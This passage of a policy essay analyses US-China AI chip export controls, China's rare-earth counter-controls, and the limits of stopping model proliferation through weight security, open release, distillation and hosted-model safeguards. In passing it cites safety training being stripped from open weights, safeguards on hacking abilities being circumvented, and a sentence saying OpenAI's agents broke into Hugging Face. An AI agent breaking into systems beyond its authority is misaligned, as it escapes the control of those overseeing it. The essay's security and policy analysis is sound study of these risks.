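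Huawei, however, already has more customers than it can supply, so Nvidia's absence does little to increase the number of chips Huawei can make this year. It probably lets Huawei charge more, and it makes investors and programmers more confident that Chinese chips are worth their money and effort. Those effects are likely to matter most around the end of the decade, if Chinese memory production catches up.

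Beijing also protects Huawei from foreign competition. In 2025, according to press reports, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, told the largest ones to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and barred foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly held up H200s that Washington had just agreed to license, before Beijing let some companies buy limited numbers. Nvidia could reply that Beijing would be less keen to replace its chips if Washington had never cut off the supply, which is probably true. But Beijing now knows that Washington can do so, and issuing licences won't change that. Even if Washington lifted every control tomorrow, the Chinese government would still want Huawei to win the Chinese market, and would probably let in only as many American chips as it needed in the meantime.

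### Dependence on American software

Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA software to write code for its chips for almost twenty years. Moving that code to another company's chips takes time and introduces errors. If Chinese developers stayed with CUDA, the argument goes, Washington would keep some influence over them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly found the remark insulting and pressed companies harder to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip.

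The plan undermines itself because dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier might cut the customer off, and a customer who expects that has a reason to take on the work of switching early. DeepSeek has already published code for running one of its models on Huawei's chips. The software argument makes more sense for countries that Washington has no plan to cut off, such as Brazil or Malaysia. A company there that builds on CUDA may well stay with it for years, and American rules that delay its chip orders could one day send it to Huawei, though Huawei has few chips to offer at present.

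### The AI companies that want controls

Companies that build AI models mostly take the other side. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported a 2025 bill that would have required Nvidia to serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

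American laboratories also have a commercial interest in the controls. They are short of chips, so a chip that China can't buy is one more for them, and a Chinese competitor with fewer chips can serve fewer customers. DeepSeek charges about a seventh of Anthropic's price for its leading model, which gives Anthropic a reason to want it held back. However, Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025, at a cost it put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. You could almost predict a company's opinion of the controls from whether it sells AI chips or buys them, so neither side's opinion is strong evidence for or against them.

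### China's charge of containment

China objects to the motive for the controls and to their legality. After the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, its commerce ministry said the United States had "generalized the concept of national security, abused export controls", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one country applies its law to dealings between others. It also complained that the rule went against understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

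American officials have given China grounds for its reading. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Opening the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott spoke of a race with one winner and of preserving American "dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The restrictions have also spread beyond exports. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

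The United States usually replies that the controls cover a small part of trade and that China's armed forces can use whatever its companies buy. This is a good reason for having controls, but it does not refute the charge of containment, which is fair for American policy on advanced computing and exaggerated for trade as a whole. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. Provocation is harder to avoid when controls come with talk of dominance.

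China has a reasonable legal case against the US chip controls but no effective way to pursue it. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid limits on exports, but they let a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security, in certain circumstances. When China brought a complaint about the controls in December 2022, the United States answered that the WTO has no authority to judge national security. A WTO panel had rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and held that a government must invoke security in good faith and not to disguise a commercial aim. But the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. China's own record also weakens its position, because it lost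 a WTO case in 2014 over its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as magnets and lasers.

### China's counter-controls

Restricting rare earth exports is now China's most effective reply. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring a licence to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

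Ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025, China responded by adding five more rare earths to its export control list. It also claimed control over goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made chips, and said it would individually review exports for making advanced chips. When Trump and Xi met three weeks later, Washington agreed to suspend its subsidiary rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its new controls for the same period.

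| Chinese measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | Draft, with advance registration |

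The suspensions are short. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November China extended its suspension of the rare earth controls for two months, preserving part of the 2025 deal. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that the two governments were formalising a longer truce before Trump and Xi met again. A short extension lets Beijing renew the threat every few weeks without giving anything up. In September, AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that a return of the controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

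The threat of a rare-earth cutoff limits which chip controls are worth imposing. Suppose Washington values a new control at 30 and puts the damage from a cutoff at 100. The control is worth imposing only if the chance that China retaliates with a cutoff is below 30%. If stockpiles and new refineries halved the damage, the threshold would rise to 60%. To reduce the damage, the Pentagon bought a stake in America's main rare-earth mining company in 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan did something similar after China held back shipments in 2010, and cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. China's leverage should shrink as others build refineries, just as America's should shrink as China learns to make better chips. Neither side knows which will happen first, and each has some reason to use its leverage while it lasts.

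Beijing has other ways to retaliate. In August 2026 it tightened export controls on drones and their parts, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company would need a licence to install such a model in a Saudi data centre, but not to let Saudi customers use it on servers in China. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler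 licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls would give China much less leverage than rare earths do. American companies can manage without Chinese AI technology, and foreigners mostly use Chinese models that anyone can download. The draft largely does not restrict those models. It may mainly affect Chinese start-ups that want to move their technology abroad.

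Both ministries threatened to retaliate for the November rule but did not say how. But a week later Beijing extended the truce on gallium and similar metals, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It seems to have decided that the rule was not worth ending the truce for, or that the threat would be more useful in January, when the extension ends.

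### Allies

The controls require Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies to give up customers for the sake of an American policy. Chinese buyers accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2025. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that it was becoming harder to believe the restrictions were about national security. Samsung and SK Hynix both own large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 Washington replaced their open-ended permission to import that equipment with a licence for 2026. A company cannot easily plan a factory that will run for decades if it needs foreign permission every year.

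The AI boom has softened these losses. ASML's total sales reached a record in 2025, and the Korean companies can sell all the high-bandwidth memory they make to Nvidia and its competitors. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license Nvidia's H200 for China while pressing the Dutch government to restrict older ASML machines further. Each policy might make sense on its own, since a chip becomes outdated in a few years while a machine can make new chips for decades. But an ally sees an American company gaining permission to sell while its own company loses it.

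### Countries in the middle

The abandoned AI Diffusion rule would have limited most countries other than the closest American allies, including Poland, Israel, India and Switzerland, to importing chips with a total processing performance of about 790 million each through 2027, with certain exemptions. That is roughly 50,000 H100s. The rule also split the European Union, putting 10 members in the top tier and 17 below, although goods move freely among them. The Polish government and the EU protested. The Trump administration still treats countries differently, but now decides case by case.

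The Gulf states have benefited from this. They have money and cheap energy, and G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Chinese equipment from its systems to reassure Washington. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. On the figures used earlier, each allocation has about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus.

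Southeast Asia has done badly. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four countries the rule names there, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers they could not deliver servers already on order. BIS has good reason to worry about Malaysia, given the gap in the trade statistics and the servers customs officers seized there. Still, the rule holds up smugglers and honest local companies alike, while largely exempting those companies' American competitors.

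Critics of the nuclear treaty make a similar complaint about privilege. India never signed it, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" because it let five states keep the bomb and forbade it to everyone else. In 2008 India got an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules through its friendship with the United States, which urged the group to grant it, even though exporters had created the group in response to India's first nuclear test.

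The imbalance in AI is already large. Since 2022, only about 18% of AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China. Much of the gap is due to money rather than controls, since few countries could afford a frontier data centre even if nobody restricted the chips. But chips are useful for far more than weapons, so a state that cannot get them gives up more than one that forgoes nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty also promised states that gave up those weapons civilian technology and eventual disarmament by the nuclear powers, while the chip controls promise nothing comparable. The complaint would be weaker if countries could earn freer access by meeting published conditions, such as location checks and inspections, instead of negotiating a deal with the White House.

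### Selling and denying in Washington

A White House spokesman told Newsweek after the December hearing that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping America's most advanced chips from Chinese shell companies. It has been less consistent on almost everything below those chips. It reversed itself on the H20 within months and later allowed the much faster H200, but then restricted rentals abroad. The rental rule came in the week Trump was due to visit China, amid divisions in the administration over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

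Congress is more united. Scott said the two parties were "of one mind" and that the door to China "must be slammed shut". CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that after the hearing his committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December, though Lutnick said he would come. Trump has been much friendlier to Nvidia. He phoned Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive in late 2026, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

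Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged that Huang's friends in the administration stood to make a lot of money from the sales. Whether or not that is true of individuals, the government itself has a financial interest, since it takes a share of what China pays. A 25% tariff on the roughly $1.4 billion of H200s that had reached China by November would come to $350 million, which is tiny for the Treasury but about one and a half times BIS's annual budget.

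Using the controls in trade talks does more damage to their credibility. In July 2025 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the H20 restriction as a "negotiating chip" in talks with China. Critics ask why lower tariffs or a supply of magnets would make a chip safe for China to have if it is otherwise too dangerous.

Governments trade away things that matter to their security, so a bargain doesn't prove that the original fear was false. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles that both considered valuable, and a reliable supply of rare earths is a security interest too, because fighter jets and missiles need them. But in arms control each side gives up something to reduce a shared danger, whereas the 2025 deal mixed chips and minerals with tariffs and soybeans. Bessent's remark supports China's claim that the security argument is a cover for commercial aims, and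 it gives the Dutch a reason to wonder whether Washington might trade away the next restriction after ASML has lost the sales.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China whatever the president wanted, so allies and chip companies would know the rule for those chips. The president would also have less to offer Beijing if it again threatened to stop exporting rare earths.

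## Can the spread of the models themselves be prevented?

A government can stop selling chips to a country at any time, but nobody can take back a model that other people have copied. A copy costs almost nothing to make, works as well as the original and never wears out. Sending the one-terabyte model in the earlier example over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. The owner may never notice the theft, because copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, whereas a stolen chip would be missing from the inventory.

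In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online, and Meta could do little more than ask websites to take them down. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Gade and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could undo the safety training of a version of Meta's next model for less than $200.

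Outsiders can gain access to a model's abilities in four ways. They can steal the weights, download them if the developer publishes them, train their own model on its answers, or use it as customers while it stays on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off access afterwards only in the last case.

### Theft

In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual scale for protection against theft. A system's security level (SL) depends on the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

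| Level | Strongest attacker it would probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
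| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The report identifies 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that helped write the report.

No company publishes its security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart judged that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3 in 2026. If that is right, they could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. Some security failures have required far less capability. On the day in April 2026 that Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached it through a contractor's access.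 They could use the model, which is less serious than having its weights.

The large size of the weights helps defenders. If a data centre limits the data leaving the building that holds the weights to a million bits a second, copying a terabyte takes about three months, which leaves time to notice. Research methods lack this protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a rival can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A terrorist group would have little use for a better training method because it lacks the chips to apply it. A rival great power might gain more from the method than from the weights, which will be out of date within a year.

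### Should laboratories try to keep out great powers?

Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to keep weights from rogue actors, but they think that securing them against a superpower is implausible and destabilising, for the same reasons that they oppose fortifying data centres. Their escalation ladder puts the theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage.

Others want security against great powers as soon as possible. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach the top of the scale. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people with the same aim, worries about sabotage as well as theft. Once AI systems do most AI research, she argues, a laboratory that loses a few weeks to an attack might never catch up. Sabotage would therefore matter even if China's models were already as good and there was nothing worth stealing.

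Thiergart acknowledges that SL5 would be difficult. It might require disconnecting the most valuable systems from outside networks, and whether a company could still serve customers from them is, in her view, an open question. Government security clearances take too long for the industry, and separating staff so that each group knows only its own work, as intelligence agencies do, would slow research too much. Engineers would also have to treat the AI as a possible insider threat, a concern that became more concrete when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out what data centres would need.

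Company plans have been less ambitious. In 2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that no laboratory will reach SL5 in the next year or two. Their argument about stability is weaker, because it assumes that the threat of sabotage restrains states, and there is little sign of that so far. Letting great powers steal weights also makes it harder to keep the weights from terrorists, since every state that takes a copy has to guard it. If each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing its copy, the yearly risk of a leak is 5% with one holder and about 19% with four. SL4 looks like a reasonable target for now, because it would stop routine spying and a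 rival would have to make stealing a particular model a priority.

### Deterring theft

The United States could also threaten to punish a state that steals a model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank what the field should work on. It ranks a national policy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI first in importance, but not among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

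Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, and a short public warning that leaves the exact response open. The response could include economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties. No office in the US government is currently responsible for such a policy. They also note that the government can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack, but has more trouble proving it in public. A warning that is too rigid could force an escalation nobody wants, and declaring a laboratory a strategic asset signals to rivals that it is worth stealing from.

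Punishing a thief cannot recover stolen model weights, so the threat of punishment has to deter the theft beforehand. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to a thief who has a 50% chance of stealing it. The attempt is then worth $5 billion, ignoring what it costs to mount. If the thief expects the United States to respond only a quarter of the time, the response would have to do more than $20 billion of damage to deter the attempt. The United States would hesitate to do that much damage to China, which could cut off rare earths in return. If better security reduced the chance of success to 10%, just over $4 billion of damage would be enough. Deterrence is therefore a poor substitute for security, though it could supplement it.

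Employees of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, helped write the paper. The company would profit from several of the other recommendations but would gain much less from this one.

### Open release

A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up control of them. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and in the CAISI tests they trailed the best public American models, which are closed, by six to eight months.

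Small open models also catch up with the frontier quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, models running on a good gaming computer will match today's best closed models on general tests by the end of 2027.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line against releasing the weights of any model with expert-level virology skills. Open models may already be close to that level. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems that Götting and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. By December 2025 an open model from DeepSeek was only slightly below o3 on Epoch's general capabilities index. The DeepSeek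 model may be worse at virology than its general score suggests, and answering questions is much easier than growing a virus. Still, a government that wanted to enforce the red line would need to settle on a test soon.

Developers might be able to release a model without its most dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about hazardous biology from the training data. The resulting models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks and were much harder to retrain for dangerous work than models with ordinary safeguards. But they could still use hazardous information if someone included it in the prompt.

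There is a good case for publishing model weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Independent researchers can examine the weights, and start-ups can build on them without asking a competitor's permission. Openness also keeps a few firms and governments from controlling access to AI. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish them. China's draft export controls also largely exempt open releases.

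Most of these benefits come from ordinary models, and most releases add little risk because something similar is already available. The first open model with a dangerous ability would be different, because its release would make that ability available to everyone for the first time. An American ban on such releases would do little unless China adopted one as well.

### Distillation

A company that cannot get a rival's weights can still train its own model on the answers of the rival's model. This technique is called distillation, and laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model, in secret and against the competitor's terms of use.

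OpenAI has complained about this since early 2025. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September the numbers were much larger. The following figures are from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
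|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

In June Anthropic had told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The later figure works out at 1.6 million a day. The operators may have sped up, or Anthropic may have got better at recognising their accounts. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

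The US government backs the main charge. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and that Beijing probably knows about it. Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. They may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, in which case the dates are wrong.

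Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". This fairly answers objections to the technique itself, but it does not address the fake accounts. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September of buying other people's exchanges with Claude.

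The best public evidence of how much ability distillation transfers comes from DeepSeek's 2025 test with its own R1 model. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%. It scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without using R1. Alibaba's alleged collection from Claude is nearly 190 times as large as DeepSeek's set of examples, but outsiders usually see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning.

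Anthropic adds that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it is trained on hardly mention those subjects, because it learns general reasoning. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but DeepSeek's result makes it plausible.

Distillation has not closed the gap, however. The American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, yet K3 scored less than half as well as the top American models in July's government tests of hacking ability. The copier also needs a good model to start from and chips to train it on, and by the time it has finished, the original developer usually has a newer model.

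American laboratories have responded with identity checks, mass bans and software that looks for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their rules on using outputs to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. The NSA, CISA and FBI want laboratories to share what they find and to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Honest customers whom the software wrongly flags could then receive altered answers without knowing it.

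The US government has taken less action against the companies themselves. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, notes that in April the White House promised only to "explore" measures against them. In June, Reuters reported that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to go on the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. Uren doubts that anything short of a total ban would work. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Claude on a grey market, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the official price, and the resellers can sell the records to model makers. Some resellers recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person.

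### Hosted models

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can see what customers ask for, refuse some of it and close their accounts. It usually uses software called a classifier to detect and block dangerous content, such as help with a pathogen, and know-your-customer checks, like those at a bank, to establish who is asking.

Neither classifiers nor identity checks are reliable alone. Anthropic says its classifiers work well on the biology they cover, but a growing amount of useful research could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic found about 35 research projects in 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversary states. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a classifier cannot always identify the exceptions. Identity checks fail when someone uses another person's account. One group of extortionists stole a company's access key to an AI service and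 used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Screening millions of customers for a few dangerous ones also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10 million customers are dangerous, and a check catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100,000 innocent customers along with the 99 dangerous ones. For the riskiest abilities, it makes more sense to deny access by default and approve trusted users one by one.

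Staged release gives selected organisations access to a model first, so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything as capable. Anthropic, for example, has offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations, while it sells Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking, to the public.

In June 2026 the US government tried to impose its own limits, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, access to Mythos or Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later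 the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to trusted partners, including American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards before the controls ended.

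Nobody could have switched off an open model this way. But the order also cut off every lawful user and gave foreign companies a reason to prefer Chinese models that they can keep. Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis, because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

### How much time restrictions can buy

Falling prices also make restrictions harder to maintain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 million worth of AI use today would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. Almost anyone could then afford a job that once only a government or a rich criminal gang could pay for.

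This is the cost of using a model, not of training one. Someone must first build a model capable of the task, and the user must get access to it, so low prices do not help a terrorist whom every provider refuses. They matter most once a capable model is open, because money is then the main obstacle left. The rate at which prices fall varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. At the slower rate, the $1 million task would still cost about $96,000 after two years.

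For most abilities, nonproliferation can delay access but not prevent it for good. If trusted users get a model two months before the public, and open models match it seven months after that, defenders have about nine months. That may be enough for software, because a company that repairs its systems promptly can use the same model to find flaws before attackers do, and the falling price helps it too. Hospitals and power companies with equipment they replace every ten or twenty years will struggle to keep up.

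Nine months is far too short to prepare for an engineered pandemic, because stockpiling protective equipment, improving the air in buildings and getting every company that sells synthetic DNA to check its orders would take years. Strict limits on the most dangerous biological abilities are therefore worth more than limits on hacking abilities, even if both eventually fail. Keeping such a biological ability from spreading for years would require every developer whose models had it, in China as well as the United States, to keep the weights closed and secure, which neither government requires today.
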